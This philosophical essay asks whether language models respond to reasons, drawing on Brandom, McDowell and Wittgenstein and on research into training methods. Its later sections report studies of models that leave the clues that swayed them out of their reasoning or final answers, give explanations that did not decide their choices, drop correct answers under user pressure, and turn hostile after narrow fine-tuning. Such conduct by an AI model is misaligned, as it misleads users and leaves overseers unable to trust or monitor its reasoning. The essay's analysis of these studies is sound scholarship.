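Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, start from a similar idea to the argument from the stored tradition but draw the opposite conclusion. Like Wittgenstein, they hold that for a large class of cases, we can explain a word's meaning by its use. People use words in recurring patterns, and their writing preserves some of these, so a model of the patterns captures some of the meaning. They think this is why models write so well, and that it has more to do with the structure of human language than with any similarity between models and people. They conclude that we don't need to credit the models with understanding.

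Researchers gave GPT-3, an early language model, a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, which asked whether it had had experiences that seemed strange or unfamiliar. It answered that it had felt more anxious in general and had had intrusive thoughts about the virus. The answer is easy to sympathise with, and many people could have written it truthfully, but GPT-3 hadn't been through a pandemic. Its words matched those of an honest answer, but everything that would normally lead somebody to give that answer was missing.

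For Wittgenstein, the use of a word includes its part in people's other activities. Durt and colleagues say that writing captures only some of this, and that readers fill in the rest of the context without noticing. Wittgenstein's walker follows a signpost because there is a custom of using signposts, and that custom consists largely of people walking. Someone could predict everything people write about signposts without ever having needed to find their way somewhere.

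The survey example is a good one, but it is also the most favorable case for their objection, because the answer reports the speaker's own feelings. Whether wet streets are a reason to think it has rained doesn't depend on who is asking. In algebra or tax law, most of the practice is writing, and it is much harder to say which part of the surrounding human life a model would have to share. So their objection counts heavily against crediting a model with the woman's reason for shutting the window, since the cold is a reason for someone who can feel cold. It counts much less against crediting a model with a reason for rejecting a step in a proof.

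Their conclusion about understanding also needs more support than they give it. They are probably right that models can learn to write because human language has so much structure, but children can learn to talk partly because of that structure too. Explaining how a learner could acquire an ability doesn't show that the learner lacks it.

### The objection that a model only predicts text

Many people dismiss language models more quickly. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic, has called them "little more than autocomplete on steroids". Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this sort of argument the "just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is *just* that and has no value.

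A more careful sceptic adds that statistical prediction fully explains everything a model does. One reply is that if "everything" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has admitted that models understand, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. But the sceptic could say that prediction explains all the strings of words a model produces, which both sides can describe without mentioning understanding, and that this leaves no reason to bring understanding in. That may be a bad argument, but it doesn't assume its conclusion.

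Someone who accepts McDowell's view has a reason to reject the objection that a language model only predicts text. In his terms, "it only predicts text" is an enabling description, like the physiologist's account of how the woman's arm moves. If a complete account of her movements doesn't show that she had no reason for them, then a complete account of how a model produces its strings can't, by itself, show that the model has no reasons. Prediction may also be part of how people process language, since Gomes and Shyam mention evidence that listeners constantly anticipate the next words.

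"It only predicts text" could also mean that a model's only purpose is to match what people wrote. This reading is more interesting because it concerns the standard for judging the output, but it confuses how the model came to be with what it can now do. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants, but it doesn't follow that a woman shuts a window only to have more grandchildren. Gomes and Shyam similarly argue that predicting tokens is a method of acquiring a language and implies nothing about how the language is used.

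The comparison with natural selection also shows a limit of the reply. The woman has standards besides reproduction because other people brought her up to care whether the room is really cold and whether the paint fumes are worse. If a model has any standard besides prediction, something must have given it that standard too. Most of what people wrote in its training texts was subject to such standards, but it would take a further argument to show that the model's own output is.

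The reply also gives no positive reason to think that a model responds to reasons, since it would apply equally well to a spreadsheet. We say that the woman has reasons partly because of how she responds when someone challenges them. If she thinks it has rained because the streets are wet, and a neighbour tells her about the burst pipe, she changes her mind or asks why the roofs are wet as well. During pretraining, nobody challenges a model in this way.

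## Correction, commitment and answerability in trained models

A base model, which has only been pretrained, may follow a question about a cough with three more questions about coughs, as if completing a list on a health website. In post-training, engineers and the people they hire begin to judge the model's replies, marking some as better than others. A father does something similar when he corrects his daughter for calling an orange red. Whether this puts the model in the girl's position depends partly on how the marks are used.

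### How post-training works

Training after pretraining usually starts with people writing good replies to thousands of requests. The model is then trained on these examples as in pretraining, though the loss normally counts only the tokens in the reply. One request might be "My room is cold and I have a cough. Should I shut the window?", with a reply that recommends shutting it unless there are paint fumes in the room. After enough examples, the model answers questions instead of continuing their text.

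Good answers take a long time to write, and it is easier to say which of two is better. In the next stage the model therefore writes two replies to the same request, A and B, and a rater chooses between them. Engineers use many such choices to fit a second network, the reward model, which takes in a request and a reply and outputs a single number, r. They adjust it so that its numbers predict the raters' choices by this formula:

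P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater prefers A. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and the program moves the two rewards closer together. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would predict the same choice. No reward on this scale means that a reply is right, because two bad replies or two excellent ones could have rewards of 2 and 1.

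In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a program changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Without a constraint, this process finds strange texts that the reward model overrates, so engineers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the model's earlier probabilities. If the penalty has weight β, the ideal result gives each reply a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward. Suppose replies A and B were equally likely and have rewards of 2 and 1. With β at 1, A has a probability of 0.73, and with β at 0.25, 0.98. But if the model used to write B nine times out of ten, then with β at 1 the probability of A rises only from 0.10 to 0.23. An assistant's replies can therefore depend heavily on pretraining.

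Rewards can come from programs or models as well as from raters. When a model writes code, a program can run the code and check whether it works. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a method that uses written principles, such as that a reply shouldn't help anyone commit a crime. The model criticises its own reply using a principle and rewrites it, and engineers train the model on the rewritten replies. A model then takes the rater's place and consults the principles to choose between two replies.

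### Training on ratings and training on reasons

A rating doesn't include the rater's reason for it. Suppose a rater prefers a reply that tells a woman with a cough to shut the window to one that tells her to leave it open. He may have been thinking of her cough, but the reply he chose was also shorter and more polite, and the reward model receives only his choice. Many other choices may or may not show which of these features mattered. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that human raters and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written reply that agrees with a user's mistake to a correct one.

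In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that is mostly explanation, whereas its earlier version was a list of principles. Anthropic gives reasons for the conduct it asks for because it thinks a model that understands them will do better in situations that no rule covers. It also asks to hear where Claude disagrees. Anthropic wants Claude never to do a few things, such as helping to make weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, even when an argument for an exception looks convincing. Such fixed rules can still rest on reasons, since a person can have a good reason not to reopen some questions, especially with strangers who may be trying to trick him.

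Training on reasons differs from training on ratings in its content. The mechanism is much the same, since in both cases a program adjusts parameters so that some texts become more probable. But that is an enabling description, and a neuroscientist could say something equally general about a girl whose parents explain why she should share her sweets. A model that has learned from an explanation that cold air can irritate a cough can use that reason in deciding what to advise when the user has no cough, or when the open window is the only ventilation for a gas heater. Ratings alone might have taught it only to recommend shutting windows.

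However, an explanation works as an explanation only if the learner can already follow it. A baby who hears "because your brother hasn't got any" hears only a friendly sound. The answer therefore depends on what the model learned in pretraining. If it can already tell which considerations support which conclusions, the constitution gives it reasons to apply, which is much closer to what the girl's parents do than a rating is. If it can't, the constitution is just another text to imitate, and the model will mention reasons without being guided by them. Only tests of its behaviour could distinguish these outcomes.

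### How speakers keep score

Brandom's account of assertion in *Making It Explicit* (1994) gives a more exact idea of what correction is for. Suppose the woman sees the wet streets and tells her neighbour that it has rained. On Brandom's account, she has authorised him to pass the claim on, so that if his wife asks how he knows, he can refer her to the woman. She has also taken on a responsibility to defend the claim if challenged, or else withdraw it. Brandom calls what she has taken on a commitment, and her right to it an entitlement.

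The neighbour keeps track of both her commitments and her entitlements, as a scorer does in a game. He counts her as committed to the roofs being wet too, and he will object if she goes on to say that it has been dry all day. At first he also counts her as entitled to her claim, because wet streets are good evidence of rain. When he learns about the burst pipe, he no longer counts her as entitled to it, but she remains committed to it until she withdraws it. According to Brandom (2018), speakers must know in practice what they commit themselves to, what would entitle them to it and what is incompatible with it, and by talking they move in a space of reasons.

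People can have commitments that they haven't noticed. If a woman says that the man at number nine knows nothing about pipes, and he is her own plumber, her neighbour can hold her to the claim that her plumber knows nothing about pipes. She may not agree, because she may not know where her plumber lives. Each person keeps score of what people are committed to by his or her own beliefs, and Brandom thinks there is no official score. He uses this to explain how something can be correct even if everyone in a conversation thinks otherwise. Any scorekeeper can distinguish what the others think follows from what, as far as he can tell, really follows.

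Suppose an assistant says that it has probably rained, the woman mentions the burst pipe, and the assistant replies that the pipe may explain the wet streets. Someone reading the conversation could easily keep score in this way, recording a commitment, a challenge and a withdrawal. Philosophers who discuss models in Brandom's terms disagree about whether such a record would be true of the assistant or only a convenient way of describing its replies.

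### Conforming to a pattern and following a rule

"LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" gives the fullest argument that it would only be a convenient description. Mirco Sambrotta, a philosopher in Bratislava, sets out and defends the argument in a short piece, *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* (2026), without giving the article's author or journal. Sambrotta's version of the argument is roughly as follows.

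1. What a claim means depends on what follows from it and what it rules out.
2. These are norms. They exist because speakers treat one another as committed and entitled, and one another's moves as correct or incorrect.
3. So to understand a claim, someone must be bound by the norms, and must be able to respond to them as norms.
4. Conforming to a pattern is not enough for this.
5. Training gives a model nothing except conformity to patterns.
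6. So models don't understand what they write, and their replies only simulate assertions.

Step 4 comes from Wittgenstein and Brandom. Brandom uses "regularism" for the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly. He objects that any behaviour is regular in some way. Wittgenstein's pupil who writes 1000, 1004, 1008 conforms perfectly to the rule "add two up to 1000 and four after that". Likewise, a model that gives "Paris" as the capital of France 97 times out of 100 and "Lyon" the other three times conforms perfectly to the pattern "Paris 97 per cent of the time, Lyon 3 per cent". We call "Lyon" a mistake because we hold the model to a standard other than that pattern.

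This is a good argument against regularism. The case against models therefore depends mainly on step 5, and particularly on whether post-training changes anything. Sambrotta accepts that example answers and human ratings introduce some correction. He thinks they still fall short of a child's training, because the norms that guide the learning remain "fundamentally statistical" and a model learns at most which words typically follow others.

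Post-training holds models to standards other than which words usually go together. When a reward depends on whether a piece of code works, training makes working code more probable, even if most people would have written something that fails. The method of learning is statistical, but the standard is whether the code works. When the reward comes from ratings, the standard is what raters prefer.

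Sambrotta makes a better point about how adults correct children. He says that adults take a child to have committed herself to what she said and to be answerable for it, rather than merely classifying it, so they expect her to reply, defend herself or change her mind. A rater who chooses reply A over reply B does none of this. He compares two texts, and neither the model nor anyone on its behalf replies to him. People do challenge released assistants, and the assistants answer, but these exchanges usually don't change the model's parameters, so they are not part of the training that is supposed to have made it a speaker.

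Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, argues that nobody can learn to follow rules without being answerable for getting them wrong, and that we can hold a being answerable only if we could teach it by praise, blame and sanctions. For example, when we get angry with a flatmate who eats our leftovers, this discourages him from doing it again. Machines can't appreciate reward or punishment as such, so Sambrotta concludes that today's models are not language users, though he thinks future ones might be.

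This requirement is too strong. The girl who hears "No, it's an orange" may not mind being corrected, and she still learns. The argument also seems circular, because it requires a learner to be answerable before she can learn to follow rules, yet it is hard to see how anyone could be answerable without following any. Children escape this circle because adults treat them as answerable before they are. A mother who hears her baby say something like "more" acts as if he had asked for more and gives him some. Sambrotta's argument doesn't show that people couldn't treat a machine the same way, although doing so may not help the machine become answerable.

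### Whether models are already in the game

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann has claimed that post-training places models under norms. This is plainly true in one sense, because people who understand the difference between good and bad replies decide which ones the training favours. But Sellars's clocks, which ought to strike on the hour, are under norms in that sense too, and so, on Sellars's account, are children at first. The girl moved on when she began to correct her little brother and give him reasons. To show that post-training is like her upbringing, Gubelmann would have to show that models move on too. But in a 2024 article he argued that they can't yet perform speech acts, because only autonomous beings with intentions can.

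Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes responding to norms from owning them, which the argument about regularities treats as the same. Someone responds to norms if they track what is correct, adjust when challenged and repair misunderstandings, so that a conversation can go on. They own norms if they treat what they say as commitments for which others can hold them to account. Leighton thinks that models respond to norms without owning them. His "responding" is weaker than McDowell's responsiveness to reasons, which includes treating a reason as a reason. If a model says that the capital of France is Paris, people can infer that Paris is in France and plan a trip, and the model will adjust if someone corrects it. Leighton thinks this is enough to count as taking part in language.

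Leighton reaches this conclusion by removing requirements that he thinks philosophers have added to the ordinary idea of speaking. For example, Paul Grice held that a speaker who means something intends her hearers to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because they recognise it. Models almost certainly don't have intentions this elaborate. But neither does a two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want", and a priest who pronounces a couple married relies more on his office than on his private intentions. Leighton also complains that critics move from "models lack Grice's intentions" to "models have no intentions", and then to "what they write isn't about anything", though each step needs its own argument.

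The two-year-old is a good counterexample to Grice, but she helps the sceptics about models as much as she helps Leighton. We count her "want" as speech partly because she wants the biscuit and partly because she is learning to speak as adults do. Leighton's distinction is more useful than his verdict. It lets us say that an assistant's withdrawal about the burst pipe was appropriate and still ask whether it was anyone's withdrawal. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried this on a single answer by Claude, first by pressing it into morally loaded terms and then by supposing that an empirical finding contradicted one of its premises. Claude stayed coherent and could discuss revising its position, but Muhammad concluded that it did "not cleanly own withdrawals". One answer can't establish much, but it suggests what owning a claim might look like in practice.

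Peter Wolfendale, an independent philosopher, criticises the sceptics from a similar position. Belshaw reports in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"* that Wolfendale accepts that current models have no beliefs, no intentions and no stable view of the world. He compares what they write to rumours. Many people have shaped a rumour, so nobody in particular means it, but we can still understand it, doubt it and try to trace its source. He also reminds the sceptics that people gossip, talk lazily and say things they later take back.

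The comparison with rumour is good, and it has implications beyond those Wolfendale seems to intend. A rumour can be false, but we can't ask it for reasons. We ask the person who repeats it, and she becomes answerable by repeating it. An assistant is different because people can ask it for reasons and get some.

Ryan Simonelli goes further in "Sapience without Sentience" (*Asian Journal of Philosophy*, April 2026). He adopts Brandom's distinction between sapience, which is conceptual understanding, and sentience, the awareness that animals have. He holds that possessing a concept means mastering the inferential role of a word, and argues that training on text could in principle be enough for this. A model could then understand everything it wrote without being conscious of anything. Marchettoni (2025) also argues from Brandom's theory that an AI system belongs in the space of reasons as long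 as it can offer reasons and ask others for theirs, however complex its network is.

Sambrotta and Simonelli both start from Brandom but disagree about what mastering a role involves. Simonelli thinks it is an ability that a learner shows by making the right moves, including when challenged. Sambrotta thinks it also requires being bound by the rules. We credit a child with the concept of red because of what she says and does, so Simonelli could ask what other evidence we need. But a child doesn't learn to talk through a process that favours whatever looks right to a rater. Models are trained by something like that process, so we have a particular reason to check whether their good moves depend on the reasons they mention.

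### Who answers for what a model writes

The chatbot on Air Canada's website told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which was not the airline's policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

The case fits the account in anotherpanacea's essay *Denotation Without Answerability*, on which a model can be made to answer for its failures only through a wider arrangement of technology, people and institutions. It is also a fairly clear case of what philosophers call proxy assertion, in which a machine makes a claim on someone's behalf. Sambrotta says that most conversations with chatbots aren't like this, because nobody stands behind the particular claim. When an assistant tells the woman that it has rained, its maker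 hasn't undertaken to show that it has. He prefers to call such replies "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but involve no agent who takes on the commitment.

It also isn't clear what would take on a commitment when an assistant makes a claim. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether her street flooded in 1987. It says yes, and in a new conversation the next day it says no. This can easily happen because the program picks each token partly at random. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, points out that a model may refer to the right thing and still produce false or unstable claims about it. If a neighbour had given both answers, she would have contradicted herself, and the woman could have asked her which she meant. The assistant's second conversation contains no trace of the first unless the company has added a memory. If each conversation is treated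 as a separate speaker, most of these speakers exist for a few minutes and never have to answer for what they said. Brandom doesn't discuss such a case, but his scorekeeping seems to require a speaker who lasts long enough to be held to earlier commitments.

*Asymmetric Communication*, a July 2026 paper on language games, argues that when a person and a model exchange messages, all the normative activity is on the human side. People decide whether a reply is correct, are accountable for using it, and give it whatever practical standing it has. According to the paper, improvements like a better memory would not change this, because participating in a practice of giving reasons is a position that someone occupies, not a capability. No test of behaviour could therefore show that a model participates, however capable it is. To participate, a model would have to belong to a practice where others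 can challenge it and impose sanctions, and where losing its entitlements has consequences for it.

This explains why the airline couldn't pass its responsibility to the chatbot. It is less convincing as an account of who can give and understand reasons. If people confer standing, they could presumably start to confer it on models, and the paper leaves open whether future institutions might do so. That makes it odd to say the asymmetry follows from what taking part in a language game requires. Either taking part requires something besides other people's recognition, in which case capabilities matter after all, or it doesn't, in which case only our habits keep models out.

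The philosopher Talbot Brewer, writing in The Hedgehog Review, suggests what that further requirement might be. Someone trying to comfort a friend through a divorce, he says, may stop and say "No, that's not the word for it." She is trying to be truthful and to do justice to her friend, and her words can fall short of this. According to Brewer, a model finds each word by predicting what people would most likely say, and that word only occasionally matches the one a worthy ideal requires. He thinks people who call us all stochastic parrots in the name of facing facts refute themselves, since they are holding their own words to an ideal of honesty.

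Brewer's description fits a base model better than an assistant, because post-training moves a model away from the most likely word and towards whatever earns reward. But his objection still applies to an assistant, because someone who always chose her words to please a panel of raters would also be failing her friend. The objection is harder to apply to a model that has learned from a discussion of why honesty matters. Brewer would probably say that such a model has only learned how people discuss honesty, and that a being that can't love the good can't understand it either. That claim about understanding goes well beyond what he shows by comparing likely words with fitting ones.

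### Where McDowell departs from Brandom

Brandom and *Asymmetric Communication* both trace norms to how people treat one another. In Brandom's terms, normative attitudes institute norms. He adds that treating something as correct can itself be correct or incorrect, so he doesn't claim to derive norms from mere behaviour. But he thinks there would be no commitments or entitlements if nobody took anyone to have them.

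McDowell rejects this order of explanation. Wet roofs support the conclusion that it has rained, and they would support it even if everyone on the street kept score badly. The girl could learn to see this only by growing up among speakers, but they didn't make it so. On a related point, Brandom replied to an article by McDowell in 1995 that the space of reasons is entirely social, because to credit someone with knowledge is to attribute a commitment and an entitlement to her and to share the commitment oneself. McDowell answered in 2002 that when someone sees how things are, her standing as a knower doesn't have to be built from two people's points of view.

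McDowell doesn't extend his disagreement with Brandom to machines, but if he is right, treating a model as answerable doesn't make it answerable. In 1386 a court at Falaise in Normandy tried a sow for killing a child and sentenced it to death, but the trial didn't make the sow any more able to consider whether it had done wrong. Brandom can agree about the sow, because he thinks the treatment has to be mutual and the sow treated nobody as committed to anything. Suppose, though, that an engineer gives an assistant a scorekeeping program, which records what each speaker has said, works out the consequences and asks for a withdrawal whenever two claims conflict. The assistant would then appear to treat speakers as committed to what they say. For McDowell it would still be an open question whether the assistant asks for the withdrawal because it sees that the two claims can't both be true.

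McDowell's view also rules out the opposite inference, that something doesn't respond to reasons because we don't treat it as if it did. Before the Civil War, courts in the American South refused to hear Black witnesses against white defendants. This denied them a standing that others had, and it was wrong because they knew what they had seen and could say how they knew. On McDowell's view, their ability to give reasons never depended on the court. Brandom can reply that the witnesses gave and asked for reasons every day, with each other and with the people who silenced them, so the court was ignoring a standing they already had. That is fair, but hard to reconcile with the claim that standing is whatever people confer. The case shows only that how we treat models doesn't settle whether they respond to reasons, and it doesn't suggest that they are in a position similar to that of the witnesses.

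McDowell's position gives us less to go on than Brandom's, which at least describes what scorekeepers do. McDowell says that a thinker must be able to step back and ask whether something really is a reason, but he doesn't say how to recognise this ability in an unfamiliar kind of thinker. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026), which follows the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, comes close to McDowell's test when it denies that chatbots are proper communicative agents. It argues that they adapt to what users type, but don't reflect on the norms they are acting on and change course because of that reflection. This is the right ability to look for, but someone still has to find out whether a given model has it.

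Other people's treatment may still matter to McDowell in a different way. A mother who answers her baby's first sounds as if they were requests doesn't make them requests, but she helps him become someone who makes requests. Millions of users argue with assistants as if the assistants meant what they wrote, and if companies train later models on those conversations, this treatment could have some similar effect. But the girl who called the orange red gets it right herself next week, whereas a user who corrects an assistant today may at best improve the model that replaces it.

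## Tests of whether models act on the reasons they give

A person can give a good reason for what she did and still have done it for a different one. A woman who shuts a window because a hypnotist told her to may sincerely say she did it because the room was cold, and perhaps it was. On McDowell's view, a sensible explanation is therefore not enough. The reason has to be operative, meaning that she shut the window because of it, and she has to be able to reflect on it and give it up if it is a bad one. Most people shut windows without deliberating, and McDowell requires only that they be able to reconsider when something gives them cause to.

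Both requirements have consequences that we can check. If the cold was the woman's reason, she would normally have left the window open in a warm room. If she can reflect on that reason, news of the paint fumes should make a difference to her, and somebody repeating "Shut it" more loudly should not. Researchers have run similar tests on language models, mostly to find out whether people supervising a model can rely on its explanations. They didn't design the tests with McDowell in mind, so applying the results to his view takes some interpretation.

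### Whether models admit what changed their answers

Many recent assistants reason at length in writing before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a clue that pointed to one of the options. If a model switched to that option, the clue had probably caused the switch, and they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. As Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clue only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the clue also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

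Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions from university subjects. Each clue pointed to a wrong answer. The clues included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from an answer key obtained without permission. The model switched to the wrong answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those with a written clue. Young then used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning included an admission that the answer depended on the clue. It did in 70 per cent of these cases, ranging from 40 per cent for the worst model to 90 per cent for the best.

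DeepSeek R1 scored 75 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that his clues were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition of an admission. When he rescored the same 10,276 cases by searching for telltale phrases and passing only the doubtful cases to three other models, the overall figure rose from 70 to 83 per cent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that such disagreements are hard to resolve because nobody can observe a model's real reasons directly and compare them with the stated ones. It is therefore a mistake to treat either 25 or 75 per cent as the share of a model's explanations that are true.

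Comparisons within Young's study are more informative. The rate at which models acknowledged relying on a clue was 79 per cent for the stolen answer key, 54 per cent for the professor, and 36 per cent for the model's own supposed earlier answer. A rough keyword search found the clue in about 87 per cent of the reasoning but only 29 per cent of the final answers, the part written for the user. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the clue's influence and suppress it. That may be too strong, since a student who writes up a solution also leaves out how she got there. But a user who reads only the answer gets reasons that weren't the ones the model acted on.

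Someone who can't solve a graduate chemistry problem has an excellent reason to choose C if a chemist tells her the answer is C, and McDowell thinks we can learn things this way. It would be reasonable for a model to switch to C for the same reason, but misleading for it to write half a page of chemistry as if that had led it to the answer. The experiment can't show whether the clue was a reason that the model failed to report, or only caused the model to favour C, as a noise can make someone jump.

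In other experiments, which Young describes, Lanham and colleagues cut a Claude model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The effect varied greatly from task to task, so the written reasoning sometimes leads to the answer and sometimes only accompanies it. That alone wouldn't worry McDowell, because the woman can also shut the window for a reason before she puts it into words.

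It is uncertain whether models are improving over time. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length are significantly more likely than other models to mention the cues that sway them. But Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers have found the written reasoning of some of their newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, harder to monitor.

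### Whether an explanation predicts the next decision

If a woman says that she shut the window because of the cold, we can predict that she will leave it open in July. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations of 18 models in this way. They asked a model, for example, whether a man in his forties with a certain kind of chest pain had heart disease, and why. Then they took a real case from the same data that differed in one or two details. Five other models predicted what the first would say about it, once with its explanation of the original case and once without. The score is the share of the predictors' mistakes that the explanation removed:

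score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the score would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanation helped the predictors more than one from another model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was more capable.

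Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. A simpler possibility is that the same bias shapes both a model's choices and its explanations. A man who overrates tall job candidates may mention height when he explains his choices, without having examined his own mind. Either way, the explanations are connected with how the model decides, which counts against the view that they are only the sort of thing people say.

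Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so that principle had not decided its choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

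*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to the way researchers test explanations of this kind. A model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a changed answer doesn't always show that the changed detail mattered. The paper also considers these explanations unlikely to come from real introspection. The objection to the tests is fair, but it weakens an average over thousands of cases less than a conclusion drawn from a single case, because random changes of answer would make explanations look less useful than they are.

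### Giving way without a reason

Some earlier models readily gave up correct answers when users questioned them. In a 2023 study of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants by telling them, after they had answered correctly, that the user didn't think the answer was right, and asking whether they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions, the highest rate of the five. GPT-4 did so far less often.

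In Young's newer study, every clue favoured a wrong answer. On average across the six kinds of clue, MiniMax-M2.5 switched to the favoured answer in 20 per cent of runs and Qwen3.5-27B in 45 per cent. Without a clue, Qwen3.5-27B got only about 15 per cent of the questions wrong, so it must often have switched from a correct answer.

A model that gives way may still be responding to reasons. "Are you sure?" invites someone to look again, and a Stanford professor's opinion is evidence. The supposed earlier answer is weaker evidence, because the model had just worked through the question and could see nothing wrong with its solution. The results would matter most for McDowell if they showed that models yield equally to good objections and to empty ones, because what looked like a change of mind would then be only compliance. To find out, researchers would have to give the same model both kinds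 of objection, but Young's design includes only misleading clues.

### Noticing a planted concept

To reconsider a reason, a thinker has to know in some way that it is hers. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first released by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can detect anything about their own internal states. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The result was a pattern that represented bread.

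Lindsey then told the model that he might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. He added the bread pattern to the activations on some trials and nothing on others. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best. At the most favourable strength and place in the network, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It never claimed to notice one in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. He also checked that the added patterns didn't make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

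These controls make it hard to dismiss the result as a lucky guess, but the ability is fragile. When Lindsey didn't mention injections and asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it seemed to notice in only 2 of 50 trials. He warns that the model may make up the rest of its report, such as how the thought "feels", and that the ability may not have the philosophical importance that introspection has in people.

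*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigated how models with public parameters acquire the ability to notice injected concepts. A base model claimed to detect one about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not one was there. Training on examples of good replies didn't help. The ability appeared when engineers trained a model on pairs of replies, one better than the other, and pairs from a single subject area were enough to produce some of it. So nobody taught these models to notice injected concepts, and in this respect their training resembles an upbringing, since children also acquire abilities that their parents never set out to teach.

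Still, noticing that bread is on one's mind is more like noticing a tune in one's head than like knowing why one believes something. Evans pointed out that when somebody asks whether we think there will be another world war, we answer by thinking about the state of the world, not by inspecting ourselves. Similarly, the woman reconsiders whether the room is cold by attending to the room. On McDowell's view, then, even complete failure or a perfect record on Lindsey's test wouldn't show whether a model weighs reasons.

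Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what McDowell has in mind. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to write it. By default the model said the word was an accident. When he had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as its own. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text. But the tampering also led it to take responsibility for a word it hadn't chosen.

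### Narrow training and character

The girl who learns to share her sweets becomes a more generous person, and if her parents had taught her to cheat at cards, she might have become less honest in general. McDowell's second nature is a connected character of this kind, so it matters whether training gives a model a character or a collection of separate habits.

Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with computer code and the reply contains a security flaw that it doesn't mention. They then asked the model about subjects other than code. On questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. When they kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a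 computer security class, the effect disappeared.

In the second result, the code was the same, so the model must have learned something that depended on why someone would write it, whether to sabotage a stranger's program or to teach a security class. Aristotle says that people become unjust by doing unjust acts, and here too the training seems to have changed more than the specific behavior it targeted. McDowell agreed that a vice is as much second nature as a virtue, so the model's new character being bad is no objection to calling it second nature.

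But most of the answers, even to the selected questions, stayed normal, which makes it an odd sort of character. A programmer whose employer told her to hide flaws in customers' software might refuse, or do it and feel ashamed, or persuade herself that it did no harm. The model could do none of this during training, because the procedure changed its parameters regardless of what it might have concluded about the examples. The experiment is good evidence that a model's tendencies are connected, but it doesn't show that the model could examine them and reject one. McDowell also requires that ability, which would distinguish the model's second nature from that of the dog that rolls over.

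### Claude under philosophical questioning

Experiments with thousands of questions rarely follow up on a single answer, as a philosopher would in conversation. Muhammad followed up in this way in November 2025, after asking Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude answered that adults should be free to choose their relationships and that such programs can give lonely people "genuine comfort" but also carry risks such as dependency, so regulation is better than a ban.

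Muhammad then asked Claude to reconsider in terms of "manipulative targeting" and the "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted the terms and argued for stricter regulation, but it still opposed a ban, because societies regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. He thinks Claude reached this position too easily. If companies are exploiting lonely people, the appeal to free choice is weaker, and Claude never explained why exploitation calls for regulation rather than prohibition.

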